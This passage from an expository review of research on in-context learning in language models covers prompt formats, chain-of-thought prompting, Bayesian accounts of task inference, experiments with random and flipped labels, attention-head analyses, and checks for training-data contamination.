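With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the models often did not translate at all. They instead produced another French sentence or a row of underscores, like a blank for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that excluding these failures would bring zero-shot and 64-shot scores much closer together. They did not run this comparison, which would have tested their argument more directly than the average scores do.

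They explain the failures by the range of GPT-3's predictions, which cover the ways any writer might continue a text. After an instruction to translate and one French sentence, a second French sentence is a natural continuation, because the passage to translate could be longer than one sentence. If the prompt ends with "English:", the translation is almost the only natural continuation. A long series of examples has a similar effect, since a text that has repeated a pattern many times will probably repeat it again.

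This is good evidence that OpenAI's zero-shot prompt understated how much French the models knew, but weaker evidence that demonstrations add nothing, because Reynolds and McDonell had the budget to test only one language pair and used smaller models than the full GPT-3. They say that simple format changes also improved many of OpenAI's worst zero-shot prompts, especially for question answering, but give no scores.

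The published 64-shot score of 38.3 is another difficulty for the argument, because it is five points above the bare prompt. Limits on OpenAI's service prevented a rerun of that test. The paper's own one-shot result for Curie in OpenAI's format was 7.3 points below the published one, so some unknown difference in the set-up was lowering the paper's scores. If it would have lowered a 64-shot score by the same amount, that score would have been about 31, below the bare prompt. If it would not have lowered a 64-shot score at all, the 64 pairs added five points. Even then, the pairs might have raised the BLEU score by showing the model the style of the reference translations, without teaching it any French.

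### An instruction that brings out reasoning

Reynolds and McDonell also tried prompts such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" on a few problems, without measuring the effect. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a similar sentence systematically in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They put "Let's think step by step" after each question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. A program then added this reasoning to a second prompt, which ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

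The main model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The added sentence raised its accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. With eight ordinary demonstrations, each containing a question and a final answer, accuracy was only 33.8 per cent on MultiArith and 15.6 per cent on GSM8K. Eight demonstrations with written-out reasoning gave the highest accuracy, at 93.0 and 48.7 per cent.

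The meaning of the added sentence affected the score on MultiArith. Reynolds and McDonell's wording scored 72.2 per cent and "Let's think" scored 57.5. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5, both close to the result with no added sentence.

None of the effective sentences explains how to do arithmetic, so the model must have learned the relevant methods in training. The fine-tuning may have contributed, but Kojima and colleagues found a similar gain in Google's PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, whose accuracy on MultiArith rose from 25.5 to 66.1 per cent. Smaller models gained little, as one would expect if they had less ability for a prompt to elicit.

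The results also show that a prompt can elicit a method as well as a stored answer, and the method can then solve a problem that may never have appeared in the training text. A model that has to answer in the next token must complete the whole calculation in one pass through the network, which Reynolds and McDonell compare to denying a student scratch paper. If the model writes down intermediate results first, they become part of its input, and each later step can build on them.

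Some of the gains came only from a better answer format. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent, but ending the ordinary prompt with "The answer is" raised it to 54.3 per cent without any written reasoning. The same ending raised the ordinary prompt's score on MultiArith only to 22.7 per cent, so format can't account for most of the gain there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent.

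### The argument in terms of probability

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) expresses the idea of task location mathematically. It starts from the fact that documents are usually coherent. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model can predict the next words better if it infers what kind of document they belong to, so training to predict text rewards this inference.

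A few-shot prompt can draw on what a model learned in pre-training. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 predicts "Polish". The examples suggest a text that pairs names with nationalities, but they don't mention Curie's nationality, which has to come from the model's weights.

Xie and colleagues use the word "concept" for the hidden property that makes a document coherent. If we treat each concept as a task, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the tasks that the prompt might be about:

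```
p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)
```

The first factor is the probability of the answer, assuming a particular task is the right one. The second is the probability of that task given the prompt. Demonstrations can improve the prediction by changing only the second factor.

Bayes' rule describes how the second factor should change. Each task starts with a prior probability, which reflects how common the task is in the training text. A demonstration then multiplies the odds of one task against another by the ratio of the demonstration's probabilities under the two tasks.

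As an invented example, suppose a prompt is either a French-to-English word list, with a prior probability of 0.01, or some other kind of text, with a probability of 0.99. The odds in favour of translation are then 1 to 99. Suppose also that a pair such as "menthe poivrée => peppermint" is 20 times as likely in a translation list as in the other kind of text. One such pair changes the odds to 20 to 99, two pairs to 400 to 99, and three pairs to 8,000 to 99. The table converts these odds into probabilities. It assumes that the model gives "cheese" a probability of 0.90 as the translation of "fromage", and that "cheese" almost never follows "fromage" in the other kind of text.

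| Demonstrations | Probability that the task is translation | Probability of "cheese" if it is | Overall probability of "cheese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The third column shows that the model's knowledge of French never changed, though the last column alone might suggest that it had learned French from three examples. If its French were worse, and it gave "cheese" a probability of only 0.30 as the translation, the overall probability could never rise above 0.30, however many other word pairs the prompt contained.

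The same arithmetic shows how an instruction can replace demonstrations. If the words "French:" and "English:" are 2,000 times as likely to appear in this arrangement in a translation list as in other text, they alone raise the probability of translation from 0.01 to 0.95. Adding ten sentence pairs would then increase it very little, which matches the result for the bare prompt on Curie.

### What Xie and colleagues proved

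Real prompts don't look much like the documents in the training data. A prompt might follow "Albert Einstein was German" with a sentence about Mahatma Gandhi, where a biography would probably go on to say that Einstein was a physicist. The transitions between demonstrations are therefore improbable under every concept, and could lead a model to infer the wrong one.

Xie and colleagues proved that inference can succeed despite these joins. In their setting, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. The document's concept determines the probabilities of moving between states. They assume that the language model has learned the distribution of training documents exactly, and that the prompt's concept is one of those used to generate the documents.

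The theorem applies if each demonstration carries enough information to tell the right concept from every other one. Written with the paper's symbols, the condition for each rival concept θ is:

```
Σ KL(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim
```

Here θ* is the right concept, and the sum runs over the tokens of one demonstration. The KL divergence measures the average evidence against the rival that a token from the right concept provides. The terms on the other side bound how much the unnatural start of a demonstration and the separator before it can distort the model's inference. When the evidence is larger than these errors, each new demonstration shrinks the rival's weight by some factor on average, as in the word-list example. As the number of demonstrations grows, the model's most probable answer becomes the best answer possible given full knowledge of the right concept.

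Every token of a demonstration provides evidence about the task, including the tokens in the question or sentence before the answer, so longer demonstrations help. Demonstrations with some wrong answers could therefore still point to the right task, which other researchers later tested by assigning labels at random.

The proof does not show how closely its setting resembles real language. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the proof holds for an ideal predictor under particular conditions and does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. No one can list the concepts that underlie web text, and a real network learns the distribution of its training text only approximately.

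### Experiments with an artificial language

To test whether trained networks behave as the theorem predicts, Xie and colleagues created GINC, a collection of 1,000 artificial documents with about 10 million tokens in total. A program generated each document from one of five concepts. They trained small Transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) and LSTMs (an older type) to predict the next token, then gave the trained networks prompts with up to 64 demonstrations of 3 to 10 tokens each.

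Both types of network became more accurate with more and longer demonstrations. The table gives their accuracy with 64 demonstrations of 10 tokens each, in the version of GINC with a 50-token vocabulary.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 60.2 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 81.2 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 84.7 |
| LSTM | 28 million | 95.8 |

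The researchers controlled the training data completely, so they could test what in-context learning depended on. When all the documents came from a single concept, extra demonstrations did not help. The networks also failed to learn in context when the transitions between tokens in the training text were random, even though the text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning apparently depended on training the networks to infer which of several concepts a document followed.

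Like GPT-3, the networks trained on GINC did worse in some settings with a few demonstrations than with none, then recovered as the number grew. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout lowers accuracy at first, until the demonstrations provide enough evidence to outweigh it. This could also explain why one demonstration lowered GPT-3's score on LAMBADA while fifteen raised it.

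The theory is based only on the distribution of documents, so it can't explain why one of two networks that predict documents equally well makes better use of a prompt. The 12-layer and 16-layer Transformers were equally good at predicting new documents, yet the larger one was 3.5 points more accurate with demonstrations. The LSTM beat them both with far fewer parameters, perhaps because its design is closer to a hidden Markov model.

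### Whether real models update this way

If this account is right, the learning curve should be S-shaped. The first demonstrations should have little visible effect while the task is still improbable. The model's behaviour should then change quickly around the point where the task becomes more likely than the alternatives, and level off afterwards. The probabilities in the word-list example follow this pattern, rising from 0.01 to 0.17, 0.80 and 0.99.

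Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, looked for this shape in Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained further to act as an assistant. Their demonstrations were yes-or-no answers to questions about whether the model would say a certain thing, and all the answers fitted a particular character, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. An assistant model rarely answers this way by default, but its training data presumably included enough about psychopaths for it to imitate one. The task is therefore a fairly clear case of selecting something the model can already do.

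Answers in character became more frequent along an S-shaped curve as the number of demonstrations grew from 0 to 128. The researchers described the curve with a short formula for the logarithm of the odds that the model is playing the character:

```
log odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α)
```

*N* is the number of demonstrations, *b* the starting log odds, and γ the strength of the evidence. If α is zero, every demonstration counts equally, as in the word-list example. The fitted α is above zero, so later demonstrations count for less than they would under the rule for independent evidence. With an α of 0.5, for instance, four demonstrations provide as much evidence as two would under equal counting, and nine as much as three.

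The researchers also changed the model's behaviour without changing the prompt, by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, a method called activation steering. This shifted the whole curve left or right, as a change in the starting probability would. They added one term for steering to their formula and fitted it with some steering strengths left out. Its predictions for those strengths had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. The correlation was equally high for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which needed only a few demonstrations to adopt a character.

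This close fit shows that the Bayesian formula usefully describes how the effect of demonstrations accumulates, but not that the network carries out a Bayesian calculation. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the starting odds and the strength of the evidence from the model's own behaviour, which gave them some room to adjust the formula to fit. They also fitted averages over many random sets of demonstrations, and individual prompts may follow the curve less closely. Their main task had only two possibilities, in character or not, so it is much simpler than finding one task among the thousands that a model may know.

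*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task with exact reference answers by putting sequences of flips of a biased coin into the prompt. The models often started with a wrong expectation about the coin but revised it broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The observed flips influenced the models more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias, so an instruction does not always replace examples, even when it contains the same information.

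Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to state their probabilities. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally did not follow Bayes' rule when given new evidence. Recent reasoning models did far better, especially when they could run code. But a model may weight possible tasks while predicting text without being able to report those weights, so failures in stated probabilities are only weak evidence against the account of Xie and colleagues.

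A more direct objection is that the order of demonstrations affects real models, as Filbry and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work. If demonstrations are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order. But order carries information in ordinary documents, so it would be reasonable for a model trained on them to treat neighbouring sentences as connected. In GINC, too, rearranging the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Order effects therefore rule out the simplest version of the account, in which demonstrations are independent, but not a more complicated one.

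### Tasks that pre-training did not supply

Task location can't explain how a model learns a task that is new to it. When Xie and colleagues gave a Transformer prompts from five new random concepts, in-context learning failed. In their formula, if a concept's prior probability is zero, no evidence can raise it. Yet GPT-3 used an invented verb after one definition, and it unscrambled words whose scrambled forms were probably not in its training data.

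Whether such cases refute the account depends on how broadly a task is defined. "Turn 'g.a!r/d e.n' into 'garden'" is unlikely to have appeared in the training text, but "remove the stray symbols" may have, and "apply the rule that the examples follow" describes exercises in many textbooks. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unfamiliar concepts by combining known parts, such as a familiar operation with new content. This makes the account more plausible but harder to test. If the task a model recognizes can be as general as following the rule in the examples, the model still has to work out the rule, which is learning in any ordinary sense.

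Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, propose a stricter test of whether a model can fit examples generated by a function outside the set it was trained on. Researchers can check this when they build the training data themselves. Mao and colleagues describe experiments by Raventós and colleagues, who trained Transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs from linear functions, in which each output is a weighted sum of the input numbers. After training on a small set of functions, a Transformer behaved like an ideal Bayesian choosing among those functions. After training on a large set, it behaved like least squares, a standard statistical method that works out the weights from the examples and so can fit a function that was never in the training set.

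A single kind of network can thus end up at either end of the spectrum, depending on the variety of its training data. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that similar work by Garg and colleagues found that Transformers could fit new linear functions about as accurately as least squares. But even these networks had been trained on other functions of the same type, so they learned the method for finding the weights during training and only the particular weights from the prompt. The experiments also used small networks trained specifically to fit functions from examples, and a model trained on web text may behave differently.

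Bigelow and colleagues included one task of this less familiar kind, in which they gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically swapped. The model adopted the swapped labels, but it needed many more demonstrations than it had to adopt a character. Their formula fitted this curve almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96. An S-shaped curve can therefore arise even when the demonstrations supply a link between inputs and labels that ordinary text contradicts, so we can't distinguish task recognition from task learning by the shape alone.

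## Experiments that alter the demonstrations

Researchers can change the answers in demonstrations to test whether the demonstrations teach the model a task or only identify it. Wrong answers should mislead the model if demonstrations teach it the link between inputs and answers, but should do little harm if they only identify the task, because a list of film reviews followed by "positive" and "negative" still looks like sentiment classification even when the labels are wrong.

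An invented prompt shows the idea. This version has correct labels:

```
A warm and funny film. positive
Two hours of my life wasted. negative
The cast is superb. positive
I fell asleep halfway through.
```

This one has labels drawn at random:

```
A warm and funny film. negative
Two hours of my life wasted. negative
The cast is superb. positive
I fell asleep halfway through.
```

And this one has no labels:

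```
A warm and funny film.
Two hours of my life wasted.
The cast is superb.
I fell asleep halfway through.
```

The right answer is "negative" in each case. The random labels still show which two words are possible answers and where the answer goes, but they no longer show which reviews are positive. Without labels, nothing in the prompt suggests that a label should follow, and another review would be a natural continuation.

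### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, compared such prompts on 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets. They used six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Because of the cost, they tested the two largest models on only six datasets.

They scored each model in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels after the test sentence. The channel method puts each label before the sentence and checks which label makes the sentence most probable.

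Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all of these set-ups. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Some random labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice tasks, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J kept 97 per cent of its improvement from correctly labelled demonstrations. Its classification performance fell by nearly 10 per cent but was still better than with no demonstrations.

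Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers kept the random labels but replaced the input sentences with sentences from an unrelated source, scores in most set-ups fell by a further 3 to 16 points. They suggest that familiar inputs help because a model's training text usually continues in the style it began in. Replacing the task's labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, in which the model produces the label, but by at most 2 points with the channel method, in which the label is already given.

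The layout also mattered. Prompts that contained only inputs or only labels were generally no better than prompts without demonstrations. But one model fine-tuned to use demonstrations kept 95 per cent of its improvement in classification when the prompt paired unrelated sentences with randomly chosen labels. Alternating sentences and labels was apparently enough to show this model what to produce.

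Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from their prompts in the strict sense of picking up the link between inputs and labels, but did in a broader sense that includes adapting to a format and a set of possible answers. The results fit both the idea of task location and the Bayesian account.

However, these were familiar tasks with meaningful labels. A model that already associates praise with the word "positive" can answer correctly despite a few wrong labels. This shows that it doesn't need the pairings in that case, but it might still be able to learn from them if it had to.

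### Where wrong labels do more harm

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) objected that averages over many datasets hid large differences between them. They varied the proportion of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the accuracy. On average, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. At that rate, making every label wrong would lower accuracy by about 31 points. Random labels in a two-label task would lower it by about half as much, since half of them would still be right.

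The slope of the line ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, for a hate speech dataset. On that dataset, GPT-J was as much as 80 points more accurate when the prompt had only correct labels than when it had only wrong ones. Its accuracy with wrong labels was therefore at most 20 per cent, so the labels must have strongly influenced its answers.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. Yoo and colleagues mainly used the direct method, and found that the channel method made models less sensitive to wrong labels. They also found that wrong labels did the least harm on tasks where the model was barely better than guessing even with correct labels. Such a model has little accuracy to lose, so including these tasks makes labels look less important. Min and colleagues themselves noted that GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with wrong labels on a set of financial news sentences.

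Random labels can also affect a model's predictions without changing its accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is "negative", and a model gives it a probability of 0.95 with correct labels in the prompt and 0.60 with random ones. The model answers correctly both times but is much less certain with random labels. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, therefore measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. They tested models from the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon families on nine tasks, adding demonstrations until the context window was full.

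When a model beat chance with correct labels, random labels almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. This effect grew with the number of demonstrations and tended to be greater in larger models. Min and colleagues had used 16 demonstrations and only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, so they tested under conditions where the effect is small.

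Labels can matter even more when the demonstrations resemble the test item. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on political texts, including reports of violence in Pakistan that the models had to sort into 12 categories. For each new report, a program added the 20 most similar reports from the training set to the prompt, along with their labels. This raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.548 to 0.774 on a scale of 0 to 1.

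The researchers then removed the language model and chose the most common label among the similar examples. This recovered 74 to 93 per cent of the improvement on the two datasets where demonstrations had helped most. Much of the useful information was therefore in the labels of the similar examples. When Mishra and colleagues kept the demonstration texts but changed their labels, the models' predictions moved towards the new labels. Changing the written definitions of the categories affected the predictions much less.

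### Flipped and invented labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels contain a rule that a model could learn, because every positive review is labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". A model that learns from the demonstrations should reverse its answers, while one that relies on the ordinary meaning of the words should not.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on six two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations of each label. They scored the answers by the ordinary meaning of the labels, so a model that always followed the flipped demonstrations would have an accuracy of 0, and one that guessed would have about 50 per cent.

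The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-following models, fell from 90.3 per cent with ordinary labels to 22.5 per cent with flipped ones, which means it followed the new rule most of the time. The PaLM base models fell as low as 31 per cent. GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing, and the accuracy of smaller models changed little. The larger models were therefore better at setting aside the usual meaning of a label, even though they presumably knew that meaning at least as well as the smaller ones did.

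Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". These words have no usual connection with the tasks, so a model can learn what they mean only from the demonstrations. The large models lost little accuracy, much less than the small ones. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did no better than chance with these labels, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above chance.

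Fine-tuning on instructions apparently made PaLM models better at learning new labels but also more reliant on the meanings of familiar ones. It raised the smallest model's score by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but none of the fine-tuned models scored below chance when the labels were flipped.

Model size does not, however, cleanly separate models that learn flipped labels from those that don't. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight flipped demonstrations to the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy on film reviews was 47.4 per cent, against 92.5 per cent with correct demonstrations. The flipped labels disrupted the model's usual answers but did not teach it to reverse them. The short prompt may partly explain this result, since Bigelow and colleagues got the same model to adopt swapped labels for financial news by giving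 it many more demonstrations. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with just over a billion parameters, some of which were not Transformers, learned flipped labels on some tasks.

Even with long prompts, the labels' usual meanings kept some influence. Kossen and colleagues found that models could predict flipped labels better than chance, but with less certainty than ordinary labels, and their performance stopped improving before this gap closed. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once the prompt contained many demonstrations. The models needed more demonstrations to learn labels such as "A" and "B" than ordinary labels, but fewer than flipped ones.

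### Separating task recognition from task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, designed an experiment to measure the two abilities separately. They define task recognition as what a model can do by looking at the inputs and the labels without using the way they are paired. In symbols, a model that relies only on recognition satisfies:

```
p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)
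```

Here *x* is the test input and *y* is the answer. Such a model would make the same prediction if someone shuffled the labels among the demonstrations. Task learning is the ability to learn a new relationship between inputs and labels from the demonstrations.

An ordinary few-shot prompt lets a model use both abilities, so Pan and colleagues compared it with two altered versions, each meant to allow only one.

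| Condition | Labels in the demonstrations | Ability the model can use |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Correct labels in ordinary words | Both |
| Random | Ordinary words, assigned at random | Task recognition |
| Abstract | Numbers, letters or symbols, assigned consistently | Task learning |

In the abstract condition, a prompt might label every positive review "1" and every negative review "0". The researchers removed words such as "sentiment" from the prompt because these would reveal the task. They also noticed that models tended to associate "0" with negative reviews even without demonstrations, so they drew a new assignment of numbers to categories for each test item.

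They tested GPT-3 in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion, and Meta's OPT models from 350 million to 66 billion. The 16 datasets covered sentiment, hate speech, topic, stance, and the relation between two sentences. Prompts contained up to 32 demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the results over three wordings.

Accuracy in the random condition hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance and the smallest OPT model about 5 points above, so even these small models could evidently recognize many of the tasks.

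In the abstract condition, by contrast, large models improved as the number of demonstrations grew, while small models did poorly however many they received. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with ordinary correct ones. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but stayed below its score in the gold condition. Abstract labels mostly gave lower accuracy than random ones in small models or with few demonstrations, but much higher accuracy in the largest models with 32 demonstrations.

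Performance with abstract labels also depended on the difficulty of the task. It rose faster for sentiment than for natural language inference, where a model has to work out how two sentences are related before it can connect that relation with a label. Numbers and letters worked better than symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because they are more common as labels in ordinary text.

These results largely explain why Min and colleagues found so little harm from random labels. Most of their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and at that size task recognition accounts for most of the benefit of demonstrations. As models grew, the gold score improved while the random score stayed flat, so random labels did more harm.

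The flat score is an imperfect measure of recognition. Kossen and colleagues point out that a capable model might notice that the labels follow no rule and imitate this by answering at random. If larger models are better at both recognizing tasks and noticing random labels, the two effects could cancel out and leave the score flat. Pan and colleagues caution that, in the abstract condition, a model might match the pattern of labels to a concept from pre-training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

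The way the two abilities develop during pre-training is some evidence that they are distinct. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) gave the random and abstract tests to versions of models saved at different points in training. In all eight models they examined for this, one score sometimes rose while the other fell, and in some models this happened more than half the time. Among six models trained in the same way, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the conflict was generally weaker in the larger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room to develop both abilities with less interference.

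### Separate attention heads

An attention head is a Transformer component that gives different weights to the tokens in the text so far and copies information from them to the current position. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for heads that contribute mainly to one of the two abilities. Their main model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which they tested on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt.

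The researchers ranked the attention heads by how much their output affected the model's next token. The heads they called recognition heads pushed the prediction towards any of the task's labels, such as "positive" or "negative", rather than an unrelated word such as "banana". The learning heads favoured the correct label over the other labels. They then removed the top 3 per cent of each kind in turn.

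Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the task's labels fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20 per cent. Accuracy collapsed as well, since an answer that isn't one of the labels can't be right. Without the learning heads, most answers were still valid labels, but accuracy fell by about 30 per cent because the model had lost much of its ability to choose between them.

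This difference follows partly from how Yang and colleagues chose the heads, since removing heads that promote label words should make label words less likely. They therefore also altered the demonstrations. When they scrambled the letters in the demonstration texts, removing the learning heads made almost no difference, because no meaningful link was left to learn. Removing the recognition heads was still very damaging. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the learning heads did about as much harm as before, while removing the recognition heads did much less.

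The second alteration helps justify the name "learning heads". With ordinary labels, a head that favours "positive" after a good review could be using the word's usual meaning, which the model learned in pre-training. The heads still mattered when the labels were "0" and "1", where only the demonstrations show what each label means.

Yang and colleagues also recorded the output of the recognition heads on few-shot prompts and added it to the model's activations on prompts without demonstrations. This raised zero-shot accuracy to about the few-shot level. On these tasks, then, the model's main difficulty without demonstrations was identifying the right set of answers. Once it had done so, what it had learned in pre-training was usually enough to choose the correct one.

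### New labels for familiar categories

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn from a prompt what labels such as "foo" mean. In one example, an unpleasant restaurant visit has the label "bar" and a gorgeous evening with friends has the label "foo". The models chose the right label in about 20 per cent of cases with one demonstration of each label, and in 96 per cent with six. Because these models are fairly small, their success suggests that the size needed for task learning depends on how a model was trained.

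The process resembles looking something up in a table. Attention heads in the model's middle layers add information about each sentence's category to the activations at the label that follows it. The activations at "bar" therefore encode both the label and the fact that it followed something unpleasant. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in later layers compare that sentence's category with the stored ones and copy the label stored with the matching category.

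The link between "bar" and unpleasant experiences comes entirely from the prompt, but the model must already be able to tell pleasant experiences from unpleasant ones. Gao and Gao found that the models did not learn labels based on the third letter of a word or on certain rules about digits, however many demonstrations they saw. The models' activations did not represent these distinctions in a form that the lookup could use. When Gao and Gao inserted the missing category information into the activations by hand, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The lookup could therefore handle such a task, but the demonstrations had not given the models the categories.

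The same analysis helps explain the results with flipped labels. Gao and Gao gave the models each prompt with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and again with the labels swapped. They measured the advantage of the label that the demonstrations supported, as a difference in log probability, and separated it into two parts. In Qwen3-4B, about 2.9 units came from the demonstrations and 2.5 from the meanings of the words. These add up to 5.4 with the ordinary labels, but when the labels are swapped, the second part is subtracted from the first, leaving 0.4, so the model has almost no preference.

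Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who had written each one. Nobody had published the messages, so the models could not have learned this task in pre-training. All the Llama 2 models did better than guessing, and the larger ones did best. The models may already have represented features such as tone, punctuation and sentence length, but they had to learn from the demonstrations which of these distinguished the two writers.

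The claim that prompts only draw out what a model learned in pre-training is therefore too strong. Models can learn from a prompt what an invented label means, partly reverse the meaning of a familiar one, and tell apart two writers whose messages they have never seen. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that, on familiar tasks with ordinary labels, much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from recognition, especially in small models. When a model does learn a new link from the prompt, it seems to build that link largely from distinctions it could already make.

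## Tracing prompted abilities to the training data

If a prompt mostly draws on what a model has already learned, researchers should be able to find the text it learned from. Suppose the prompt is "In which city was Dante born?" The training data might contain that exact question with its answer, or only a biography that mentions Florence, or thousands of quiz pages on other subjects, which show that a short answer usually follows a question. Any of these could help the model answer "Florence", and researchers can't tell from the answer alone which one did.

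OpenAI has not released GPT-3's training data, so most of this research uses open models whose training text anyone can search.

### Memorized answers

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. OpenAI's researchers tried to remove such material before training GPT-3, but a bug left some of it in. Training the model again would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect afterwards. A program flagged each test example that shared a run of 13 words (a 13-gram) with the training data, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter than 13 words. The researchers then compared GPT-3's score on the full test with its score on the unflagged examples. A lower score on the unflagged examples would suggest that memorization had helped with the flagged ones.

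On a quarter of the tests, the program flagged more than half of the examples, yet most scores hardly changed. One reason is that a shared run of 13 words often doesn't reveal the answer. The program flagged over 90 per cent of the examples in QuAC and two other reading tests, but in every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the source passage without the questions and answers. GPT-3 could have learned background information from these passages, but not the answer to a particular question. In a test of German-to-English translation, the matches were mostly snippets of news in one language, without translations.

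The Winograd pronoun test was a more serious case. The training data contained 132 of its problems, though in a different format from the prompts, and GPT-3 did 2.6 per cent worse on the unflagged problems. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score was 3 points lower on the unflagged questions. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were easier.

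LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was also substantially contaminated, but GPT-3's score on the passages not flagged as contaminated was within half a point of its score on the full test. Sanh, Webson and colleagues still suspect that contamination helped GPT-3. Their model, T0, scored 40.5 per cent on GPT-3's version of the test, while the similarly sized 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 72.5. But the two models also differ in design and training, which could account for much of the gap.

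OpenAI's researchers acknowledged a weakness in the comparison with unflagged examples. If those examples happened to be easier than the others, the comparison could hide a benefit from memorization. The researchers thought this was unlikely to have happened on so many tests at once. A search for exact matches will also miss test questions that are worded differently in the training data.

The researchers searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems in the test set, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 problems, and an equivalent search for subtraction found 2 of 2,000. GPT-3 solved most of the test problems when given demonstrations, so it could have copied only a small fraction of its correct answers from text in those forms.

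### Training on the task without the test

A model can also benefit from other examples of the same task, even if none of them contains a test question. Sanh, Webson and colleagues suspect that trivia websites help in this way. They named three such websites, but they did not measure how many were in the pre-training data or train a model without them.

T0's developers searched C4, the web text used to pre-train the model, for examples from their test sets. They sampled 1,000 problems from ANLI, a difficult test of natural language inference in which a model judges how a second sentence relates to a first. C4 contained matches for 337 of the first sentences but only 6 of the second. Memorizing the first sentence doesn't reveal how the second relates to it. The HellaSwag results were more concerning. About 9 per cent of its examples matched, and its correct endings come from the same web pages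 as the texts they complete, so a model might have seen both together in training.

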